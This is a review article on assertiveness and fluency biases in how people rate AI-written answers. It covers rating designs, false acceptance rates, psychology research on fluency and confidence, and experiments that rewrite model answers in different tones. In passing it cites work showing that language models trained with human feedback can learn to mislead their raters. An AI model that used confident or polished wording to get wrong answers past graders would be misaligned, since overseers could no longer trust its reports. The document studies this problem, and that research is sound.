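# Assertiveness and fluency biases in expert ratings of AI-generated answers

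## What the bias is and how it is measured

Assertiveness bias is the tendency to judge a text more accurate because it presents its claims as certain. Fluency bias is the tendency to judge a text more accurate because it reads smoothly. Both may affect people who grade the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because graders often have little besides the text to judge by. Researchers use these grades to compare models with one another and with human professionals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers also train models to produce answers that people, or a model of people's judgements, rate highly, so errors in the grades can carry over into the models.

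A computer can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key, without anyone's judgement. But much of what people ask of a language model, such as a legal memo or a summary of a patient's history, has many acceptable versions and many ways of going wrong. School examiners faced this problem long before AI existed. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), a manual from the American testing organisation ETS, observes that open answers typically do not divide cleanly into correct and incorrect, so someone has to rate them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, relies mainly on human experts because the work is too complex to grade automatically with confidence.

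Using another model to rate the answers does not remove the bias. Developers usually build automatic graders to match human ratings, or at least check them against those ratings, and McCaffrey and colleagues warn that an algorithm that learns to predict raters' scores will also learn their biases.

### Three rating tasks

Graders of AI answers usually do one of three things: they score an answer's quality, they choose between two answers, or they mark errors.

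*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compares overall scoring with error-marking. One group of crowdworkers (paid online raters with no required knowledge of the subject) scored each answer from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group answered ten yes-or-no questions about particular faults, such as whether the answer was factually incorrect or contradicted itself. A single score is quick to collect, but a 4 for an answer containing a false claim doesn't show whether the rater missed the claim or noticed it and forgave it.

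Choosing between two answers has the same drawback. It also hides cases where both answers are wrong if raters can only name a winner or call a tie. In *ResearchQA* (2025), a test of scholarly question answering, experts saw two answers in random order and could pick the left one, the right one, a tie, or "both bad".

Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, argue that scores and preferences both measure how good an answer seems to the reader. To assess factual accuracy, they recommend splitting a text into atomic facts, single claims that a rater can check one at a time. However, checking claims separately doesn't show whether the whole text is coherent.

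Graders need to use the scale in the same way, whatever the task. Examiners give them anchor answers, which are sample answers with agreed scores, and hold calibration sessions, in which graders score the same few answers and settle their differences before grading the rest. NCES's *Calibration*, a page on the scoring of the American national school assessment, describes sets of about 10 to 20 papers for this purpose. AI researchers also use calibration sessions, and the experts who graded the work of AI agents for *ClawTrack* (2026) began with one on five practice items. It is an open question whether anchors drawn from human work prepare graders for the errors of AI.

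### Style bias, and what a preference mixes together

Style here means an answer's assertiveness, fluency, length and formatting (headings, lists, bold type and other visible layout), as opposed to its claims. Style bias is a change that style causes in a rater's judgement of an answer's accuracy while the answer's correctness stays the same.

Suppose a tenant asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit, and two answers give the same wrong deadline. One is a rambling paragraph with several "I think"s. The other puts the deadline in bold at the top and lists the steps to take if the money does not arrive. Most readers would probably vote for the second answer, but their reasons could be quite different.

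One reader may simply find the list easier to use. That is a fair reason to prefer it, since clear writing is valuable in itself and professionals reward it. Patwardhan and colleagues note that expert graders often consider structure, style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness. A second reader, who has checked the same amount of each answer, may believe that the deadline in the tidy one is more likely to be right. A third may never look up the deadline in the tidy answer, although the rambling one would have made her suspicious enough to open the statute.

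All of these readers chose the same answer. The one who misjudged the deadline and the one who skipped the check made a mistake about accuracy, but the one who wanted a list did not. An overall preference records only which answer a reader thinks is better, with no separate judgement of accuracy, so it does not distinguish these cases. A preference for confident, well-formatted answers therefore does not by itself show that style misled people about the facts.

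Asking for a separate accuracy rating helps because readers who like lists can record that preference elsewhere. But style may still affect the accuracy score. Elangovan and colleagues point to several psychological causes that could explain this, including the halo effect, the tendency of an overall impression to affect judgements of particular qualities.

To tell a misplaced belief from a skipped check, a researcher would also have to record what the raters did, such as how long they spent or which sources they opened. The distinction matters in practice because a rule that graders must look up every figure would greatly reduce skipped checks, but would help much less when a grader has nowhere to look a figure up and relies on how confident the text sounds.

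It can be reasonable for readers to rely on confidence, because it is sometimes a decent sign of knowledge. The definition of style bias therefore holds correctness fixed. The two answers to the tenant are equally wrong, so if one seems more accurate, the difference is an error.

### The false acceptance rate

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that a rater accepts as correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) calls it the false positive rate. The rater's overall error rate also counts right answers that the rater rejects.

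A hypothetical example shows how much the bias can matter. A model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. A rater accepts 80% of the right answers (48) and 40% of the wrong ones (16), so anyone taking his verdicts at face value would report 64% accuracy. Someone then rewrites the answers in more persuasive language without changing any claims, and the rater now accepts 65% of the wrong answers, or 26 instead of 16.

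| | Original wording | More persuasive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 40 | 16 | 26 |
| Measured accuracy | 64% | 74% |
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% |

Measured accuracy has risen by ten points although nothing has become more correct. In general, if a share *a* of the answers is right, the rater accepts a share *h* of the right ones, and the false acceptance rate is *f*, then

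$$\text{measured accuracy} = a \cdot h + (1 - a) \cdot f$$

The original figure of 64% is close to the true accuracy only because the rater's mistakes nearly cancel out. He rejected 12 right answers and accepted 16 wrong ones, so 28 of his 100 verdicts were mistaken. A measured accuracy near the true one is therefore weak evidence of careful rating.

The inflation also depends on how many wrong answers there are to accept. If the model had been right 90 times out of 100, the same jump from 40% to 65% would have added only 2.5 points. Persuasive wording therefore distorts measurements most on hard questions, where models make many mistakes and where people tend to want measurements most.

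The bias can also reverse a ranking. If a second model gets only 50 of the 100 questions right but writes persuasively from the start, the same rater would accept 40 of its right answers and, on average, 32.5 of its wrong ones, for a measured accuracy of 72.5%. The plainer model would rank lower, at 64%, even though it is more accurate.

Someone who plans to use the accepted answers needs to know what share of them is wrong. In the example, that share rises from 16 in 64 (a quarter) to 26 in 74 (a little over a third).

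### Why correctness needs its own measure

Each of these calculations requires knowing which 40 answers were wrong. If people rate confident answers as more accurate, the confident answers might really be more accurate. Cautious answers might instead contain fewer errors, since a model told to write cautiously may make fewer claims. Hosking and colleagues foresaw that their instructions about tone could also change the true error rate, so they checked a sample themselves to estimate it.

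Agreement among raters does not rule out this bias. McCaffrey and colleagues explain that an error all raters share does not show up as a difference between their scores. If ten graders all trust a firm tone, their scores can agree closely and still be biased.

There are several ways to get an independent measure, and each has its weak spot:

- A researcher can pick tasks with a key. Wen and colleagues used questions about long passages, for which three to five people without a time limit had settled the correct choice, and programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. This works nicely for tasks of that kind, which are not the tasks that need human graders most.
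- Qualified people can check each answer slowly. Wen and colleagues describe untimed experts, often several at once, as the usual source of a true standard, and as too expensive for large-scale use. If the experts read the same polished text as the raters, some of the bias could also get into the key. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own marks were not strictly unbiased.
- A researcher can put in seeded errors, mistakes added on purpose so that detection can be a simple count. The planted mistakes are certain, but an answer may contain others that nobody planted, and a planted mistake may be easier or harder to spot than one the model would make by itself.

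A reliable answer key is not enough to show style bias, because a rater may accept 40% of wrong answers simply because he doesn't know the subject. A study also has to compare false acceptance between styles, on errors that are equally hard to find. This is hard to ensure when comparing two models, because the better model may make fewer obvious mistakes, in which case raters will miss its remaining mistakes more often regardless of style. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this by computing false acceptance only on questions that both versions of their model got wrong, but the versions could still be wrong in different ways on the same question.

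### Who does the rating

Crowdworkers are relatively easy to recruit in large numbers, but the usual screening tests diligence more than knowledge. Hosking and colleagues, for example, required native English speakers with a perfect approval record on earlier tasks. Elangovan and colleagues list using crowdworkers for specialised work as one cause of inconsistent ratings, and suggest identifying unqualified workers with an "exam set" of questions with known answers. Students may know much of a subject without having practised it. Domain experts, people with professional qualifications in the subject of the answer, can recognise some errors from memory and have a better idea of which claims to check. It seems reasonable to expect less style bias from them, but this is a prediction, and experts who are hurried or slightly outside their field may rely on the same cues as anyone else.

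The word "expert" can be misleading. Wen and colleagues use it for their evaluators, who were freelancers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, by their own account) and students of computer science or electronic engineering. Hosking and colleagues put the word in quotation marks when describing their own annotations.

The groups of graders also differed in both expertise and time. The freelancers had three minutes for a question about a passage of several thousand words, and the students had ten minutes for a program. The professionals who graded for Patwardhan and colleagues averaged over an hour per comparison. If two such groups missed different numbers of errors, the cause might be knowledge, time, pay or the task itself.

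### What each kind of evidence can show

Psychology experiments can show that wording and ease of reading change belief, because the experimenter controls exactly what differs between two statements. These experiments don't establish whether the same effect occurs when a grader uses a scoring guide to assess a long technical answer.

Experiments that change the style of an answer measure the bias more directly. They can show that style causes the change in judgement, provided the rewriting leaves the claims unchanged.

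Large sets of preference votes show which styles people favour in ordinary use, and they contain enough votes to reveal even small effects. They are poor evidence about accuracy because a vote reflects both a liking for clear writing and a belief that the content is true.

In a blind comparison, qualified raters can grade realistic work without being told who or what wrote each answer. The blinding is often imperfect because style can reveal the author. If there is no answer key, a win for the AI may reflect better content, better presentation or an error that the rater missed.

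Checking ratings against known errors directly measures the false acceptance rate, which is how often graders accept answers that contain errors. This can explain why graders miss the errors only if the study also varies the answers' style or otherwise rules out lack of knowledge and lack of time.

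## Why people believe confident and easily read text

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists found that the way a claim is presented affects how readily people believe it. Four explanations matter for grading: processing fluency, the confidence heuristic, the halo effect and the appeal of an expressive speaker. People, not AI models, produced the statements, testimony and lectures in these experiments, and most participants were students.

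### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is the ease with which a reader takes in information. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, note that this feeling of ease affects many judgements, including how much people like something and how true it seems. Smooth prose and clear print both create it, and print is convenient for experimenters because they can alter it without changing the words.

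In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. They varied only the colour of the letters, which appeared on a white screen. Blue and red letters were easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue ones were harder. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as guessing would produce, and the easier-to-read ones significantly more often. The colour of a statement has no bearing on its truth, so Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading had raised belief.

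The effect was small, at d = 0.13. The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.13 means that a random score from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Repeating a statement increases belief in it more than making it easy to read does. In the usual experiment, participants read some statements and later judge whether those statements, mixed with new ones, are true. They judge the repeated statements true more often, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The standard explanation is that a statement is easier to process the second time. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found an effect of d = 0.39 between ratings of the same statement before and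 after repetition, and 0.50 between repeated and new statements. But a grader usually sees an answer for the first time, so the weaker effect of easy reading is probably a better estimate of the bias in grading.

*Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which some statements had high colour contrast and others low. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more. After combining these results with published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast on belief may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

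Wording is closer to what distinguishes one AI answer from another, and its effects are also modest. Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *The relevance of syntactic complexity for truth judgments*, wrote trivia statements in simple and complex versions. Participants read the simple versions faster but, in two experiments with high statistical power, did not judge them more likely to be true. In a third experiment, which used improved statements of equal length, participants believed the simple versions slightly more.

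An earlier finding about concrete language shrank in the same way. In 2010, Hansen and Wänke reported an effect of 0.48, from 46 participants: people believed a statement more when it used an action verb (a poet "wrote" a play) than when it used a more abstract phrase (the play "is by" the poet). Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with about five times as many people, once in classrooms and once online. The effects were 0.08 and 0.11, and neither was clearly different from zero.

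Some wording effects may still be real. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, describes an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people judged rhyming aphorisms more accurate than unrhymed ones. But fluency theory has trouble explaining the null results, because readers did find the clear and simple statements easier. In his doctoral thesis *The Repetition-Based Truth Effect* (2025), Schmidt observes that the theory can explain his own null results only by assuming that readers sometimes discount ease as a cue. The theory is hard to disprove if it can explain null results this way.

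The effect of style may also depend on whether readers have something to compare a text with. Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) found that placing related photographs beside claims raised belief when participants also judged claims without photographs, but had no effect when each participant saw only claims with photographs or only claims without them. This suggests that style matters more when a grader compares two answers than when she scores a single answer. The prediction is tentative, since Aktepe and Heck found no effect of sudden changes in contrast.

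Impressive vocabulary can make text harder to read. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) took application essays for graduate study and replaced their words with longer synonyms from a thesaurus. Stanford undergraduates found these versions harder to read and were less willing to admit the applicants. In other experiments in the same paper, readers thought an author was less intelligent when the text was a more complex translation or used a font that was hard to read. An AI answer full of jargon should therefore not benefit from being hard to read. However, Oppenheimer's readers were judging authors, and people may think less of an author without believing each claim less.

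Readers stopped penalizing authors for hard-to-read text when the cause of the difficulty was obvious. Oppenheimer gave some readers a page that had plainly come from a printer low on toner, and they rated its author as more intelligent than readers of a clean copy did. They seem to have overcorrected for the bad printing. A warning about style might therefore help graders, but it could also make them too harsh on well-written answers.

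### The confidence heuristic, and its price

People who use the confidence heuristic take a source's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004) tested this heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* with two fictional financial advisers, who gave the probability that each of several stocks would rise. The moderate adviser's probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other adviser gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident.

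In all three experiments, college students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In the second and third, the advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable students thought the advisers were. A liking for clear advice could explain the preference, but the effect on perceived knowledge is a mistake about competence.

In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney and colleagues (2007) found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it than when she had been unsure. After the error was revealed, the less confident witness could seem more credible than the confident one. They concluded that people care how well a source's confidence matches its accuracy. A witness who admits doubt about the point she gets wrong has shown that she knows the limits of her memory, so her other statements remain believable.

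These findings are consistent with each other if the confidence heuristic is a default that people drop when they learn how accurate an adviser is. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested this idea in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*. Participants who learned how accurate the advisers were gave low credibility ratings to those who were confident but wrong. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate.

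In the same experiments, participants became less interested in buying an adviser's record as the adviser's confidence rose. Confidence raised trust and also discouraged participants from making the check that would have corrected it. A grader may similarly look up a hesitant claim but accept a firm one without checking it, as the third reader did in the tenant example.

### The halo effect

In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and friendly in one and cold and distant in the other. Each of 118 undergraduates saw one interview and rated him. Those who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one found the same features irritating.

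The students were unaware of this effect. Those who saw the cold instructor said that their dislike of him had not affected their ratings of his accent and other features. They believed instead that these features had made them like him less. A grader's claim that she ignored the formatting is therefore weak evidence that she did.

A grader who likes the layout of an AI answer could give it a higher accuracy score in the same way. But nobody can look up whether an accent is pleasant, while a grader can check some of an answer's claims. The effect should therefore be weakest for facts the grader has to compare with a source, such as a date or a dose, and strongest for loosely defined qualities such as "rigour" or "depth".

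### The Dr Fox lecture

In the best-known demonstration with professionals, a hoax described in *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired an actor to play "Dr Myron L. Fox", an authority on the application of mathematics to human behaviour. He lectured on game theory in the education of physicians. His coach had him fill the talk with contradictions, invented words and non sequiturs, and deliver it with warmth and humour. He spoke first to 11 psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers who trained others. A second group of 11 mental health professionals and a third of 33 educators and administrators watched a recording. All three groups gave him mostly favourable ratings on a short questionnaire.

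The experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. It did not compare the lecture with a dull version or a sound one, so nobody can tell how much of the approval was due to the speaker's delivery, his invented credentials or politeness. The questionnaire asked about qualities such as organisation and interest, and a listener could honestly say that a speaker had stimulated her thinking without believing him. The listeners were also professionals in fields other than game theory.

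In *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original recording of the Dr Fox lecture to several samples of students, who again rated it favourably. But when asked directly about learning, the students did not claim to have learned much. They had enjoyed the lecture without being deceived by it. The study is therefore better evidence that an overall rating can hide a low opinion of the content than that charm makes experts believe nonsense.

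### Whether knowledge protects

Easy reading can raise belief in a claim even when the reader knows it is false. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised students' belief even in statements that contradicted what they knew, such as a claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. The students took the knowledge test after judging the statements, so the statements could have influenced their answers. Fazio (2020), in *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods*, measured knowledge beforehand and still found the effect.

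Researchers disagree about how this happens, and the two main accounts make very different predictions about experts. Let *K* be the probability that a reader retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* the probability that she relies on ease of reading, and *G* the probability that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. If ease comes first, she consults her knowledge only when she is not relying on ease, and she accepts a false statement with probability

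$$F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

If knowledge comes first, ease matters only when she fails to retrieve the answer, and the probability is

$$(1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,G]$$

Each expression is a false acceptance rate. The table gives hypothetical values for a novice who retrieves the answer 10% of the time and an expert who retrieves it 90% of the time, with *G* set to one half.

| | Plain text (*F* = 0.2) | Easier text (*F* = 0.4) |
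|---|---|---|
| Novice, if ease comes first | 56% | 67% |
| Novice, if knowledge comes first | 54% | 63% |
| Expert, if ease comes first | 24% | 43% |
| Expert, if knowledge comes first | 6% | 7% |

For novices it hardly matters which account is right. For experts it decides whether fluent writing is a serious problem or almost none.

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues concluded from their data that people sometimes judge a statement by how easy it is to process, even when they know the relevant facts. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges this. It reanalyzed earlier data, allowing for the possibility that knowledge helps people less in rejecting false statements than in confirming true ones, since a reader has to recall the right fact and also notice that it conflicts with the text. The results then did not clearly favor either the original conclusion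 or the alternative, that people rely on ease only when they lack the knowledge.

A new experiment with 198 online participants added absurd falsehoods that almost anyone would recognise as false. Repetition raised belief by d = 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for absurd ones. The account in which knowledge comes first fitted these results well, and the alternative fitted them badly. In a second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg received hints before each statement, and some hints helped them recall the relevant fact. The results again favoured the account in which knowledge comes first.

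The dispute is unresolved. In *Multinomial Models of the Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, Schmidt and Heck ran three experiments whose results suggest that repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones. This fits the account in which people rely on ease first. However, they could not rule out the other explanation, that repetition only makes people more likely to answer "true". On balance, knowledge seems to reduce the effect considerably without reliably removing it.

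How readers use their knowledge also matters. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, report that people can avoid the effect of repetition if they focus on accuracy when they first see a claim. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) found that reading claims as questions only reduced the effect. Graders have an advantage because their job is to judge the answer from the start, but they may lose it if they first read for general quality.

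None of these experiments tested professionals on claims in their own field. A systematic search found 181 studies of repetition, all from Western universities and most using convenience samples. The nearest evidence on experts concerns a different cue, irrelevant neuroscience, which Weisberg and colleagues (2008) added to good and bad explanations of psychological findings in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. Lay readers and students on a neuroscience course found the bad explanations more satisfying with the addition, but neuroscience experts did not. The experts knew enough to see that the extra material explained nothing, and the Dr Fox audience lacked that kind of knowledge.

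### What graders should be expected to do

Suppose three lawyers each grade a confident and a hesitant version of the answer in the tenant example, both giving the wrong deposit deadline. The first handles such disputes every week and knows the deadline, so she should reject both versions. The second has never practised housing law but must read the statute before scoring, so she should also reject both. The third neither knows the deadline nor checks it, and only she should rate the confident version higher. Style bias should therefore be largest for errors that fall outside a grader's specialty and take a long time to verify, and close to zero where a check is quick and required. If the check is quick but optional, some bias should remain, because a confident answer gives the grader less reason to check.

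Once a grader has noticed an error, assertiveness should count against the answer. The results on witnesses suggest that the grader will trust its other claims less than if it had been worded tentatively, and the halo effect could lower its scores for unrelated qualities. The position of an error may therefore matter, since a glaring mistake in the opening paragraph should make the grader more wary of the rest, while a subtle one on the fifth page, after four pages without an obvious fault, should be easier to miss.

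Feedback should weaken the bias toward fluent answers. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach argued that people rely on ease of processing to judge truth because they have learned that true statements tend to be easier to process. After training in which the easy statements tended to be false, participants began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Graders might adjust in the same way, but only if they regularly learn which fluent answers were wrong.

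Confidence should influence raters more than visual polish does, because the results on colour and sentence structure are weak. But that comparison comes from studies of advisers and trivia, whereas an AI answer can combine a firm tone, smooth prose and tidy headings over several pages. Experiments that rewrite AI answers, such as Hosking and colleagues' experiment on assertiveness, test the prediction more directly.

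## Experiments that change the style of an answer

Experiments that compare a confident answer with a hesitant one need both answers to be equally accurate. This is hard to arrange because a model told to change its tone usually changes its claims too. Most raters in these experiments were lay people recruited online.

### Assertive and cautious answers

The claim that raters trust assertive AI answers too much goes back largely to Hosking and colleagues. They asked five models from 2023, including Llama 2 13B Chat and Falcon 40B, to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer "how to" questions. They varied the style with instructions that the raters never saw. One instruction was to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if the model knew the topic very well. Another was to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. A third was to use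 technical language, and a fourth was to use words suited to a child. Some answers were written without a style instruction.

Crowdworkers made 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers, including quality checks. One group scored quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked. The authors then marked 300 answers for each type of error. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as faulty. An inconsistency is a misstatement of something in the request, such as when a summary misreports the article.

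| Style instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistencies: crowdworkers | Inconsistencies: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, while the authors marked them half as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones. The crowdworkers' ratings therefore made assertive answers look the most accurate, although they were among the least accurate by the authors' count.

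These figures put a rough lower limit on the false acceptance rate. If every answer the crowdworkers marked as factually wrong really was wrong, they caught 57% of the wrong cautious answers and 9% of the wrong assertive ones, and falsely accepted the other 43% and 91%. But some of their marks were probably false alarms, in which case the true false acceptance rates are higher, possibly much higher for cautious answers. The experiment therefore shows that tone changed how often crowdworkers reported errors, but it is weaker evidence that a cautious tone helped them find real ones.

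The authors' percentages also come from few answers. If the 300 answers were spread evenly over the five styles, each style had 60, and the authors found about 6 factually wrong answers among the cautious ones and 14 among the assertive ones. That is too few to establish that the assertive answers contained more errors. The gap between the authors' and the crowdworkers' percentages is firmer evidence, since it grew from about 5 points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones, but its exact size is uncertain.

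The researchers told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Crowdworkers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour across the experiments, which works out at less than three minutes a pair. In that time they had to read the request and both answers and look for seven kinds of error in each. Many probably skipped the fact-checking, and a firm tone may have made skipping it easier. Several crowdworkers also marked each answer and the researchers used the most common verdict, so an error that only one crowdworker noticed didn't count. This widens the gap between the crowdworkers and the authors in every style, but doesn't explain why the gap was widest for assertive answers.

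### What else the instructions changed

The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main results and report that including them would not have changed the conclusions much. The remaining answers also differed in content, so comparing them tests much more than tone. For example, when asked how to make sloe gin, one model normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it said that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how distillers make ordinary gin. Under the assertive instruction, it gave a different recipe, which involved simmering the ingredients.

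The difference in content can't easily explain the main result, though. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so a careful rater should have found fewer errors in them. The authors did, but the crowdworkers found more.

A general dislike of the cautious answers is a more plausible explanation. Crowdworkers gave them the lowest quality scores, and this may have affected their accuracy ratings. An earlier experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch doesn't make the answer's facts less true, and the researchers had told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. Crowdworkers still marked these answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. This looks like the halo effect, so the extra error marks on cautious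 answers could be a penalty for being unhelpful.

That explanation fits the assertive answers less well. Their quality scores were only slightly higher than those of ordinary answers, yet crowdworkers marked about half as many factual errors in them, while the authors marked slightly more than in ordinary answers. The case for assertiveness bias is therefore stronger for assertive answers than for hesitant ones, though it still depends on the authors' marks, and the authors knew what they were testing.

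Complex language had no such effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors about equally often in simple and complex answers, while the authors found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones. Technical vocabulary doesn't seem to have made crowdworkers trust the answers more than they should have, which fits Oppenheimer's finding that long words do not make an author seem more intelligent.

### Tone and overall quality scores

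Across the answers, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of the effect is unclear, since raters may like assertive answers or may see good answers as assertive.

Factual errors had little influence on the quality scores. In the earlier experiment, on 900 texts, the researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered an answer's score when the others stayed the same. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered them much less. This estimate may understate the effect of factual errors because it used error marks from other crowdworkers. If those crowdworkers missed as many errors as the later experiment suggests, the marks were a poor guide to which answers were wrong, and factual errors would appear to matter less than they do.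 Raters also can't penalise errors they don't notice, so the small effect doesn't necessarily mean that they care little about facts.

Crowdworkers who looked for specific errors before giving an overall score produced scores that matched their error marks more closely. Putting accuracy questions first on a grading form may therefore reduce the influence of tone on the final score, though it can't help with errors the grader misses.

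### Stated certainty when the answer is fixed

A cleaner experiment would keep the model's answer the same and change only how sure it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, came close. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from a test that runs from school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the main style experiment, 179 American crowdworkers read an answer with an explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

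Each answer came in nine versions, which combined a stated confidence level ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Each participant saw a question only once, and the researchers spread the versions evenly over the questions. Answers were therefore equally likely to be wrong at every confidence level.

Participants gave answers worded as "not sure" the lowest probability of being correct, "somewhat sure" a higher one, and "sure" the highest. The evidence for both increases was very strong for every model, because the data were over 100 times more likely if the increase was real than if it wasn't. This is the best evidence in these experiments that assertiveness changes lay readers' judgements of accuracy.

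Even here, the explanations changed along with the tone. One question was about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer was their velocity. GPT-3.5's long "not sure" explanation included the objection that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader could have lost trust because of that argument rather than the hedge. The versions with no explanation avoid this problem because they differ only in stated certainty, but the main analysis of its effect combines all three lengths.

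Participants also had good reason to respond to these statements. They usually lacked the knowledge to judge the answer, and the researchers told those with trivia questions not to look anything up. The participants were wrong only because the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to correctness and had not told them.

Models could base such wording on the probability they assign internally to an answer, which is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the ratings in which the wording happened to match that probability, with "not sure" for low values and "sure" for high ones. In this selection, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording is a useful cue if it accompanies answers that are likely to be right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) argues that models systematically fail to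 express their uncertainty, which leads people to rely on wrong answers.

The experiment provides little evidence about experts because hardly any participants knew much about the subjects. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the answers than those who did not, but this comparison was between novices who rated their own knowledge differently. On the multiple-choice questions, participants scored about as well as the model whose answer they had just read. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

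### A null result on medical advice

The main evidence against an effect of tone comes from Denecke and Gabarron's *But it sounded confident* (2026). In August 2025 they showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short AI-written exchanges in which a chatbot gave medical advice about chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn or a child's fever. Denecke and Gabarron judged ten pieces of advice accurate and five inaccurate, but no clinician checked their judgements. Eight exchanges sounded confident and seven tentative.

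Accuracy had a large effect on trust. Participants trusted inaccurate advice 2 points less than accurate advice on a 7-point scale. For each piece of inaccurate advice, between 11% and 36% of them agreed that it was accurate. Denecke and Gabarron conclude that tone has limited influence.

But participants did not hear the difference in tone. Averaging the published ratings of how confident the chatbot sounded gives these results:

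| | Confident wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Inaccurate advice | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Participants rated the chatbot as more confident when its advice was good than when it was bad, whatever the wording. They may have decided first whether they believed the advice and then rated its confidence to match. Because the tentative wording didn't make the answers sound tentative, the study can't show that a tentative tone has no effect.

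The study has other weaknesses. Tone, accuracy and disclaimers did not appear in every combination, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. The statistical model of trust did not include tone. The tests of tone compared how confident the chatbot sounded with how willing participants were to follow its advice, instead of comparing confident wording with tentative wording.

On average, 17% of participants accepted the confident wrong advice and 31% accepted the tentative wrong advice, the opposite of what assertiveness bias would produce. The exchanges covered different health problems, so the comparison can't show whether tone caused the difference. Still, one confident exchange included the claim that "Heartburn is never dangerous", while a tentative one included the suggestion that a headache with visual disturbance was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". The first claim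 is so sweeping that a reader with no medical training can doubt it. Confident wording can make an error easier to notice if it turns a plausible guess into an absolute rule. A moderate claim in a steady tone may therefore be more likely to mislead a grader than a wild overstatement.

### Longer answers and revised answers

Longer explanations raised trust independently of stated certainty. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants gave answers with long explanations higher probabilities of being correct than those with short ones, and gave the lowest probabilities to answers with no explanation. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34.

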